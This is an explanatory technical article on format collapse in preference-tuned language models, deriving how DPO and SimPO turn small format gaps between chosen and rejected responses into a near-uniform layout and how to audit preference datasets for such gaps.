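# Output diversity and format collapse in preference-tuning data for language models

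## Preference pairs, the two training losses and what format collapse means

Format collapse is a language model's use of one format for requests that call for different ones. Suppose three people write to the same assistant. The first asks for a leek and potato soup recipe, and the assistant replies with a bold heading, bulleted ingredients and steps, and an offer to suggest a side dish. That format suits a recipe. But the assistant uses much the same format for the second person, who wants a short note for a colleague whose father has died. The note has the heading "Condolence Message", one bullet each for sympathy, memories and practical help, and a closing offer to adjust the tone. The third person asks what year the Suez Canal opened, and the assistant replies with a heading, four bullets with the year 1869 in the second, and an offer to explain the canal's history.

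In format collapse, the form of a model's answer no longer depends on the request, even though the facts may all be right. This is a common complaint. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) describes a conversation among developers about bullet points for casual questions and bold headings that nobody requested, though this evidence is anecdotal. One likely source of format collapse is preference tuning, in which developers train a model on pairs of responses, one marked better than the other. If the better responses mostly share a layout that the worse ones lack, the model can learn that layout along with whatever else made those responses better.

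"Format" here means the form of a response apart from its content: layout, length, headings, lists, bold text, and opening and closing phrases. Researchers usually break it into features they can check separately. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) records headers, lists and Markdown emphasis as separate yes-or-no indicators, which a parser can detect. It uses a language model to label formulaic openings and closing invitations, because the same sentence can be a stock phrase in one place and a real question in another. In *ReFormBench*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the format features that appeared when ten models answered 910 questions with no format instructions. After merging duplicates, they had 66 features in eight categories. The same list covered over 95% of the feature instances in the answers of each of four further models, so current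 models seem to share a fairly small set of format features.

Some papers use the same words for things other than the layout of the answer. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) use "format" to mean the chat template (the hidden markers that separate user from assistant in the prompt) and "diversity collapse" to mean similar content. They asked for a random news item 1,024 times. With the full template, the headlines were overwhelmingly about science, while the bare instruction also produced sport, health and politics. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) uses "format collapse" to mean that one model followed long lists of instructions less well when they were written as prose or tables instead of plain text.

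### From base model to preference pair

A language model is a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which it builds up token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one):

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. The model samples its response from this distribution, so two runs on the same prompt can differ. A plain condolence note and a bulleted one both have some probability before and after tuning, but tuning changes how often each comes up. In a collapsed model, responses with one layout have nearly all the probability for nearly every prompt.

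A base model is a language model that has been pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that a base model continues text in the manner of its training data and has no particular tendency to follow instructions. If asked for a condolence note, it may write one, or it may write another request in the same style.

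Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes that gap. Developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to imitate the responses. Every token in a response has equal weight, so a token that opens a bold heading counts as much as one that gives part of a date.

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both responses and a person picks between them, though many developers use an existing public dataset instead. The judge, which picks the chosen response, can be a person, a language model or a reward model. The pair records which response the judge chose, but not why. In one example from *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), GPT-4 preferred response B, a slightly more rigorous solution to a mathematics problem, over response A, but preferred A once it had bold text. The paper's examples are hand-picked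 and don't measure how often this happens, but they show that a response can be labelled "better" because of its layout alone.

A reward model is trained to score responses. Developers usually start from the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it so that chosen responses score above rejected ones. The standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores. A reward model can be used to label new pairs or to provide the scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a penalty discourages the language model from drifting away from its starting point.

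### The DPO and SimPO losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can pursue the goal of RLHF without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning, by minimising a loss computed directly on the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

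Here $g(y)$ is the gain of a response, the change in its log-probability since training began:

$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The other symbols are these:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
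- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets before training.

A response's gain measures how much its probability has changed from the reference model, which is the model at the start of training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' gains, and it falls as the chosen response gains more than the rejected one. The loss can therefore fall even when both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one drops faster. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little influence, because the size of each update depends on how wrong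 the current ordering is.

SimPO comes from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*. It keeps the overall shape and changes what goes inside:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a(y_w) - a(y_l)\,] - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

SimPO drops the reference model and replaces the gain with $a(y)$, the response's average log-probability per token, where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens. The target margin $\gamma$ is a positive constant by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. SimPO thus favours a model that gives the chosen text a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected text, whatever either probability was at the start of training.

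A made-up example shows how differently the two losses can treat the same pair. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50. The model in training gives them log-probabilities of −240 and −65, and the reference model gives −250 and −60. Under DPO, the chosen response has gained 10 and the rejected one has lost 5. The gap is 15, which $\beta = 0.1$ scales to 1.5, for a loss of about 0.20. Under SimPO, the averages per token are −1.2 and −1.3, a gap of only 0.1. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is −0.3 and the loss is about 0.85. Further training on this pair can therefore reduce the SimPO loss much more than the DPO loss. The mismatch also appears in real training. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

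The symbol $\beta$ appears in both formulas and invites confusion. In DPO it sets the strength of the pull towards the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues derive their loss from an ideal solution in which the probability of a response is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward. Take two responses that are equally probable under the reference model, with rewards that differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$ the better one ends up about 2.7 times as probable as the other. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) draws out the consequence, that a single constant sets both how much the reference model counts and how sharply the tuned model concentrates on its favourites.

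SimPO has no reference model to pull towards, and $\beta$ only scales the reward. A pair reaches the target margin when its per-token gap is $\gamma/\beta$, which is 0.25 in the example above. Meng and colleagues recommend $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Moving from DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1 to SimPO with $\beta$ at 2.0 therefore does not hold the model closer to its starting point. According to Meng and colleagues, a SimPO model stays near its starting point because of a small learning rate, preference data that covers many domains and tasks, and the general robustness of large models. They measured a small drift in their own runs. Training on a narrow dataset removes the safeguard of broad coverage.

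Both losses use the probability of the whole text, including the tokens for headings and bullets, and neither has a term for format. The model can therefore learn a layout that is common in the chosen responses.

### Variety of what, and across what

Output diversity is how much responses differ, and the phrase covers several quantities that can move separately. One distinction concerns the prompts. A tester can send the same prompt many times and compare the answers, which gives diversity within a prompt. Or the tester can send many different prompts, keep one answer to each, and compare those, which gives diversity across prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, defined the two formally, the first as the diversity of $\pi(y \mid x)$ and the second as the diversity of $\pi(y)$, the mixture of responses over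 all inputs. The other distinction is between variety of format and variety of content. The opening example gives an instance of each combination:

| | Variety of format | Variety of content |
|---|---|---|
| **Within a prompt** (twenty requests for the same condolence note) | Some notes are plain prose, some have a heading | The notes mention different memories and offer different help |
| **Across prompts** (the soup, the note, the canal) | A list for the recipe, prose for the note, one sentence for the year | The answers concern soup, a death and a canal |

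The assistant in the example has lost the diversity in the lower left cell and kept that in the lower right. Its answers differ in content because the requests do, but they all have the same layout. It may also have kept the diversity in the upper right cell, if twenty answers to the condolence request contain twenty different sets of bullets. A second assistant might always give the same soup recipe in the same list, the same condolence note in the same prose, and "1869" in the same short sentence. It would have no diversity within a prompt, but it would not suffer from format collapse, because its format still changes with the request.

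Such splits have been measured, though rarely for layout. Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. On measures of wording and meaning, RLHF gave much less diversity than SFT within a prompt and slightly less across prompts. They read the small loss across prompts as evidence of "mode collapse", a bias towards one style whatever the input. This is limited evidence about headings and lists, since short summaries hardly vary in layout. When they applied the same measures to models for general instructions, where layout does vary, they found no meaningful differences and suspected that the measures work poorly on long answers. In their slides, Kirk and Mediratta call one of these measures "form diversity", but the term refers to distinct runs of words, not layout.

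*ORPO* (2024) introduced another preference loss that needs no reference model. It reports that Phi-2, a small model, gave more similar answers to a repeated prompt after ORPO than after DPO, but less similar answers to different prompts. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 108 open-ended programming tasks, treating two programs as equivalent if they returned the same outputs on the same test inputs. Preference-tuned models wrote programs with less variety in wording and syntax, but no less variety in what the programs computed. In creative writing, their wording became more varied, so the direction of the effect on wording depends on the task.

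### When one format is the right one

Many uses call for a single format, and varying it would be a fault. A program that extracts names and dates from the output needs the same structure each time, and an added greeting can break it. A coding tool may need code with no commentary. A company may require every support reply to open with the case number and close with a signature. Uniform layout across responses to a single prompt is also often harmless, as when all twenty soup recipes come as lists.

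Variety is also useful only when the outputs are good. Shypula and colleagues found that a base model scored as the most diverse of three on a standard measure, even though very few of its programs ran. They therefore measure diversity only among outputs that pass a quality test, and by that measure preference-tuned models were more diverse than SFT and base models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also finds large quality gains alongside falling diversity. For format, the equivalent test is whether the layout suits the request. A condolence note written as a table, for example, would add variety but fail that test.

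Using one format is a fault when the model applies it to requests that call for something else. How serious the fault is depends partly on whether users can get another layout by asking, which Gao and colleagues roughly tested. They took each model's answer without format instructions as its default, then gave instructions that contradicted the default, such as a ban on bullets where the model had used them. Kimi K3, the best of the ten models, met a single such requirement in every variant of the instructions that contained it 80% of the time, and a set of three 50% of the time. For the weakest model, the figures were 55% and 16%. The benchmark deliberately keeps difficult instructions, so these results overstate how often models fail in everyday use, and much of the difficulty lies in combining requirements. When one model, Qwen3.6-27B, faced one requirement at a time, it met 87% of those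 that contradicted its default and 91% of those that agreed with it. The default therefore has a small but real effect when users specify a layout. Someone who asks when the Suez Canal opened won't specify one, and will get the model's default format.

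## How uniform chosen responses become a fixed format

A modest surplus of lists among the chosen responses can produce a model that writes almost only lists. DPO multiplies the starting model's probability of each kind of response by a factor that depends on how much more common that kind is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) worked out that factor exactly in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*

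### The density ratio

For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the probability that the chosen response is $y$, and $\pi_l(y)$ the probability that the rejected response is $y$. Pan and colleagues assume that the two responses are drawn independently. In real pairs they often aren't, which has consequences discussed below.

Now pick any two responses, A and B. Under independence, A appears as chosen against B with probability $P = \pi_w(A)\,\pi_l(B)$, and B appears as chosen against A with probability $Q = \pi_w(B)\,\pi_l(A)$. Write $h = \beta\,[g(A) - g(B)]$, where $g$ is the gain, the change in log-probability since training began. The part of the DPO loss that concerns these two responses is

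$$-P\log\sigma(h) - Q\log\sigma(-h)$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $P\,\sigma(-h) = Q\,\sigma(h)$. Since $\sigma(h)/\sigma(-h) = e^h$, the minimum lies where $e^h = P/Q$, or

$$\beta\,[g(A) - g(B)] = \log\frac{\pi_w(A)}{\pi_l(A)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(B)}{\pi_l(B)}$$

The right-hand side splits into a term for A and a matching term for B. One set of gains can therefore satisfy every pair of responses at once: each gain is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}$, plus a constant that all responses to the prompt share. Undoing the logarithm gives the result of Pan and colleagues, who prove it by a different route:

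$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The result doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption. DPO treats the logarithm of this ratio as the response's reward, whatever the judge's reasons for choosing. A bulleted answer earns reward because bulleted answers appear more often among the chosen responses, even if the judge picked those responses for their accuracy.

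### A ten-point difference, worked through

Suppose that responses come in only two formats, lists and prose, and that the reference model writes each half the time. Lists make up 60% of the chosen responses and 50% of the rejected ones. Suppose also that the ratio depends on format alone, so that every list has the ratio 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and every prose response has 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The odds of a list against prose at the optimum are then

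$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\left(\frac{1.2}{0.8}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.5^{\,1/\beta}$$

| $\beta$ | Odds of a list | Share of lists at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | about 69% |
| 0.1 | about 58 to 1 | about 98% |

At $\beta = 1$, the model matches the rate in the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues note that this holds whenever the rejected responses come from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value used in their experiments, the model exceeds that rate by 38 percentage points. They give 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range, and at 0.03 the odds would be about 740,000 to 1.

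The overshoot comes from the way $\beta$ enters the loss. In this example, half of the pairs compare a list with prose, and the list wins 60% of those. The loss is lowest when $\sigma(h) = 0.6$, or $h \approx 0.405$. Since $h$ is $\beta$ times the rise in the log-odds of a list, those log-odds must rise by 0.405 at $\beta = 1$ but by 4.05 at $\beta = 0.1$ to fit the same 60% preference. A small $\beta$ therefore magnifies any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses.

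These percentages assume that the density ratio depends only on format. In real data it also depends on content, and a thoughtful condolence note in prose may have a much higher ratio than a careless one in bullets. The formula also applies to one prompt at a time. If the surplus of lists came entirely from recipes, an ideal learner would write lists for recipes and leave condolence notes unchanged. Preference datasets rarely allow this, because they usually have only one pair or a handful for each prompt. The network has to generalise from some prompts to others, and it can easily generalise a format that wins on many kinds of prompt. Lists can therefore spread from prompts where they are overrepresented to requests that call for something else.

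Real training also stops well before the optimum. Pan and colleagues trained for two epochs (passes through the data) with a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and Meng and colleagues trained for one epoch at comparable rates. The push also weakens during training, because a response gains probability only while it wins more often in the data than the model's current gains predict. Training therefore moves towards the 98%, and the next section examines how far a real run gets, using an experiment with deliberately biased pairs.

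### Why the difference between the sides matters

If every chosen response is a list and half of the rejected ones are, the ratio is 2 for lists and 0 for prose. Zero to any positive power is zero, so the optimum has no prose, whatever the value of $\beta$. If every chosen and rejected response is a list, the ratio for prose is 0/0, and the formula provides no information about prose. Pan and colleagues prove that a response absent from the data keeps its probability in an idealised setting where each response's probability can be adjusted independently. That assumption does not hold in a network, where all responses share the same parameters.

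If lists make up 90% of both the chosen and the rejected responses, the ratio is 1 for each format and the share of lists doesn't change. If they make up 60% of the chosen responses and 70% of the rejected ones, the share of lists at $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 50% to about 1%, even though most chosen responses are lists. The shift comes from the format gap, which is the share of chosen responses with a feature minus the share of rejected ones with it.

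Uniform chosen responses are still especially risky, because the same percentage-point gap between chosen and rejected responses changes the odds of a list more when the percentages are near 0 or 100. If 60% of chosen responses and 50% of rejected responses are lists, the odds of a list increase by a factor of 1.5 at $\beta = 1$. If the figures are 99% and 89%, the gap is also ten points, but the odds increase by a factor of about 12, since prose is eleven times as common among the rejected responses as among the chosen.

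The independence assumption matters here too. A judge usually compares two samples from the same model for the same prompt, and the two are often alike. If the gains depend on format alone, a pair of two lists or two prose answers says nothing about format, and only the mixed pairs count. The same shares, 60% and 50%, can come from quite different sets of mixed pairs:

| List chosen over prose | Prose chosen over list | Share of lists at $\beta = 0.1$ |
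|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 40% of pairs | about 90% |
| 30% of pairs (independence) | 20% of pairs | about 98% |
| 10% of pairs | none | 100% |

In the bottom row, 90% of the pairs carry no information about format, yet the optimum contains no prose because prose never wins in the pairs that compare the two formats. The overall shares show which format the data favors but can badly understate how strongly.

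### When the model supplies the rejected responses

One result in the same paper seems to contradict this account. Pan and colleagues consider a form of online DPO in which people or a stronger model write the chosen responses in advance, and the model in training keeps supplying fresh rejected ones. For small $\beta$, they show, the gradient of the loss is approximately

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\text{SFT loss on the chosen responses} + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

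where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution is from the reference model's. The rejected responses have disappeared. Near the start of training $\sigma$ is close to ½ for every pair, so the main effect of the rejected side is an average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the model's own samples. That average is exactly zero, because the model's probabilities always sum to one. What remains is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with a weak pull towards the reference model.

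If the method amounts to imitation, the share of lists among the chosen responses would seem to be all that counts. But the difference between the sides is still there. The rejected side is now the model's own output, so the format gap is the chosen share minus the model's current share, and it closes as the model catches up. Putting the model's own distribution in place of $\pi_l$ in the density-ratio formula and solving gives

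$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_w^{\,1/(1+\beta)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/(1+\beta)}$$

With 60% lists among the chosen responses, a 50% reference model and $\beta = 0.1$, training settles at about 59% lists if the rejected responses are freshly sampled from the model. If the rejected responses are fixed, the ten-point gap between the two sides remains however much the model changes, and training leads to 98% lists. When every chosen response is a list, even fresh sampling doesn't prevent collapse, because the model's prose responses keep being rejected until it stops producing them. The calculation also assumes that the chosen responses stay fixed. When the model writes both sides, variety can fall faster, as the section on selecting pairs describes.

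Pan and colleagues tested the claimed equivalence on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had gone through SFT only. They took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, both public datasets, and used the best available response to each as the chosen one. They compared online DPO with further SFT on the same responses. The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, for which a GPT-4 model compares answers to 805 prompts with baseline answers and the result is adjusted for length. Online DPO scored 37.6 and SFT 35.8 with the UltraFeedback data, and 19.0 and 18.7 with the Open Assistant data. On each of four other benchmarks, the two methods were less than one point apart. The scores agree well, but two models with similar scores can still differ in layout.

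Their larger experiments used ordinary DPO and varied the quality of each side separately. A reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the researchers sorted them into five tiers from best to worst. The results for UltraFeedback, averaged over three runs, were:

| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
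| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Improving the chosen responses from low to best quality raised the result by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected responses changed it by about 3. In further runs, keeping the chosen responses fixed and swapping the rejected ones to widen the difference in reward score added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the difference about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

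This suggests that the quality of the rejected responses hardly matters. The paper's explanation is that two rejected sets can differ greatly where chosen responses are rare and still give similar ratios where chosen responses are common. But under the formula, the format of the rejected responses matters a great deal. If 60% of the chosen responses are lists and $\beta = 0.1$, raising the share of lists among the rejected responses from 50% to 60% lowers the optimum from 98% lists to 50%. The experiments did not test this prediction, since they sorted responses by reward score and tested for quality.

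### What gradient training adds

The density-ratio formula describes where the loss is lowest. Training reaches that minimum, fully or partly, by adjusting parameters that all responses share, so probability can shift to responses the formula does not predict.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls but the chosen responses become less probable on average. The DPO loss permits this, and some other response must then become more probable. To see which, they fine-tuned three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters for one epoch on the preferred answers, then ran DPO with one-token answers to a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became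 more probable. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

The cause lies in how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and it has another list for each possible next token. A token scores highly when the two lists point in the same direction. Training that favours "No" over "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between those two tokens' lists. If the lists are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the direction that remains may favour a third token. For longer responses Razin and colleagues measure the similarity with what they call the CHES score:

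$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

Here $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response, $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product. Higher scores mean more similar responses and more displacement. The effect also appears beyond toy prompts. DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and removing the pairs with high scores prevented the drop.

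These results show that responses outside the data do not always keep their probability. "Yes" appeared on neither side of the "No" and "Never" pair, yet its probability rose. These examples concern meaning, so extending them to layout is an inference. Two answers with nearly the same content, one in bullets and one in prose, differ mainly in layout, so the direction left after cancellation may be mostly about layout. Training on them could then favour lists in general, including lists that no judge saw. Giving both responses the same layout closes the format gap but makes them more alike, which could increase displacement.

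A related effect, which Ren and Sutherland named squeezing, moves probability onto outputs that were already likely. It follows from the way a model turns scores into probabilities. When a gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers the log-probability of a rejected token $l$, the scores $z$ change as follows:

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1 - \pi_l), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\,\pi_j \quad \text{for every other token } j$$

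Penalising a token raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains the most. For example, a rejected response might continue with an emoji at a point where the model gave the emoji a 1% chance, a bullet 60%, prose 30% and a table 9%. After one (unrealistically large) step with $\eta = 1$, the bullet has about 68%, prose 25%, the table 6% and the emoji 0.2%. Prose and tables become less likely even though the step penalised only the emoji.

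The upward push on the chosen token cancels this side effect at positions where the chosen and rejected responses share all the preceding text. Once the two texts diverge, nothing in the rejected response's context offsets it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how single training steps change a model's behaviour, extends this kind of analysis from SFT to DPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that take both images and text, links squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such pairs is small, but the gradient from the rejected side can remain disproportionately large. Rejected responses from a much weaker or very different model may often be easy negatives.

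Squeezing qualifies the conclusion about the format gap, because it can make lists more likely even when they are equally common among the chosen and rejected responses. This can happen when lists are already the model's most likely format and training lowers the probability of a series of improbable rejected responses.

### Does the objective concentrate probability by design?

The 98% in the worked example is the exact minimum of the loss, whereas displacement and squeezing are side effects of training. RLHF with a perfect reward model gives the same figure. If 60% of judges prefer a list and 40% prefer prose, the Bradley-Terry model gives lists a reward advantage of $\log 1.5$. RLHF maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model is equally likely to produce either format, the odds of a list at the optimum are $1.5^{1/\beta}$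 to 1, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the model produces lists 98% of the time.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the reward term. Average reward is highest when all probability is on the best-rewarded outcome, so maximizing it creates pressure to collapse. The KL penalty only opposes that pressure, and it needs careful tuning to do so. The paper's remedy, covered in a later section, is to change the objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues make a stronger claim in the title of a 2026 conference paper, *KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse*, which *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) cites.

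*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof starts from the same optimum. If the reference model gives every option some probability, then so does the optimum, because each probability is a positive number times an exponential. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that no option's probability reaches zero. A 2% probability of prose meets that condition, as does a probability of one in 740,000, and for a user who receives one answer, neither is much different from zero. The guarantee also requires finite rewards, and in a DPO dataset where no chosen response is in prose, the implied reward of prose is the logarithm of zero, which is negative infinity. On format, the first two papers therefore have the stronger argument at the values of $\beta$ that developers commonly use, though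 the worked example shows no overshoot at $\beta = 1$.

### How SimPO differs

Pan and colleagues derived their formula for DPO, and it does not apply unchanged to SimPO. SimPO also trains the model towards features that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, so the model can learn a format difference between them. But SimPO has no reference model, normalises for length and adds a target margin, and each of these changes how strongly training favours the chosen format.

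DPO's optimum contains $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a factor, so a format that the starting model used often keeps an advantage. SimPO's loss has no such factor. If a chosen and a rejected response both have $n$ tokens, SimPO's score difference equals $\beta/n$ times the difference between their log-probabilities. With $\beta = 2$ and 200 tokens, the multiplier is 0.01, a tenth of DPO's usual 0.1. Ignoring SimPO's margin term, a 60 to 40 preference between two such responses then requires a log-probability difference of about 40. This is 0.2 per token, and two ordinary answers may differ by that much before training. SimPO's loss depends on the absolute difference, while DPO's depends on the change from the reference model, so these figures can't be converted into a share of responses formatted as lists.

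Although Meng and colleagues measured little drift in their runs, they warn that without a reference model SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while its outputs degenerate. When they later trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at several learning rates, higher rates gave better scores on chat benchmarks and worse ones on mathematics and general knowledge. That trade-off concerns skills rather than layout, but it shows that the learning rate helps limit drift in SimPO, as the reference model does in DPO.

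DPO sums the log-probabilities of all tokens, so a longer response contributes a larger update, whereas SimPO normalises the sum by response length. Under SimPO, a five-token heading therefore makes up a tenth of the score of a 50-token answer and a fortieth of that of a 200-token one. Since elaborate formatting often comes with length, normalisation should reduce one advantage of longer, more heavily formatted responses.

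In 2024 Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's division by response length. The model then wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% when training started from a Mistral model trained by SFT, and from 32.1% to 19.1% when it started from Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Across the two models and two benchmarks, outputs became 22 to 26% longer in three cases and 6% shorter in the fourth. On held-out data, the rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without the division, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The researchers built this variant for comparison, so its failure is not evidence that SimPO itself produces repetitive text.

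The division also doesn't guarantee shorter answers than DPO's. In the original experiments, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were 26% longer than DPO's for the Mistral model trained by SFT and 3% shorter for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found SimPO's answers 13% shorter than DPO's after one epoch and 19% shorter after three. The settings were tuned separately for the longer runs.

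SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ makes a mild preference count as a stronger one. Suppose judges choose response A over response B 60% of the time. Without a margin, the SimPO loss is lowest when the score difference implies a 60% preference. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the loss is lowest at a score difference that would imply a 63% preference without the margin, and with $\gamma = 1.5$, a 74% preference. A larger margin thus amplifies the imbalance in a lopsided set of pairs, much as a smaller $\beta$ does in DPO.

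Meng and colleagues found that the ranking of held-out pairs kept improving as $\gamma$ increased, while the win rate first rose and then fell. Increasing $\gamma$ also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses, which resembles likelihood displacement. Setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the win rate by 4.7 points with the Mistral SFT model and by 1.2 points with the instruction-tuned one.

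Zhao and colleagues propose that SimPO's margin substitutes for the reference model. They rewrite SimPO as a length-normalised DPO whose reference is an imaginary model that gives every chosen response a higher average log-probability per token than its rejected partner, always by the same amount. As evidence, they report that adding a margin to ordinary DPO, which already has a reference model, did not help. Blending the real reference with the imaginary one raised the length-controlled win rate of length-normalised DPO from 44.3 to 47.5.

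DPO measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen response in each pair, relative to the starting model's preference. SimPO has no reference model and applies the same target margin, $\gamma$, to every pair, so the starting model's existing habits affect each pair's initial weight. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a pair begins with an update weight of 0.38 if the starting model already favours the chosen response by 0.5 in average log-probability per token, and 0.82 if it favours the rejected response by the same amount. Under DPO, every pair begins at 0.5. If the starting model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to lists than to prose, SimPO will at first push harder on the pairs in which prose won. That could slow the spread of lists, although it wouldn't stop it in a dataset where prose seldom wins.

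These measurements cover win rates, length and drift, but not how SimPO's layout varies from one request to the next. Meng and colleagues print a few sample answers. When asked what language people in Argentina speak, a SimPO model trained from an SFT version of a Llama base model replied with a single sentence. Another, trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, named Spanish and then added a numbered list on grammar, slang and pronunciation, which Meng and colleagues present as the better formatted answer. The two models differed in starting point and in preference data, so the loss alone cannot account for the list.

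## Checking a preference dataset before training

DPO and SimPO both reinforce whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, so a developer can check for differences in format before training. The audit starts with counts from a short script, then uses a small classifier, and ends with a test of the judge.

### Tagging the format of each response

The check starts with a table that has one row for each response and one column for each format feature. Simple text patterns find most features. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied votes from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They searched for headers (lines that begin with hash marks), lists (lines that begin with a bullet or a number), bold (text between double asterisks), fenced code blocks, and emoji. *Debiasing Reward Models via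 Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses only counts of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and double asterisks. Finding stock openings and closing offers requires a list of phrases or a language model to label them.

The script should set code blocks aside before it counts headers, because Python comments start with a hash mark and would be mistaken for Markdown headers. It should also ignore text that the judge never saw. Zilinskas and colleagues removed the models' hidden reasoning and any conversation after the vote.

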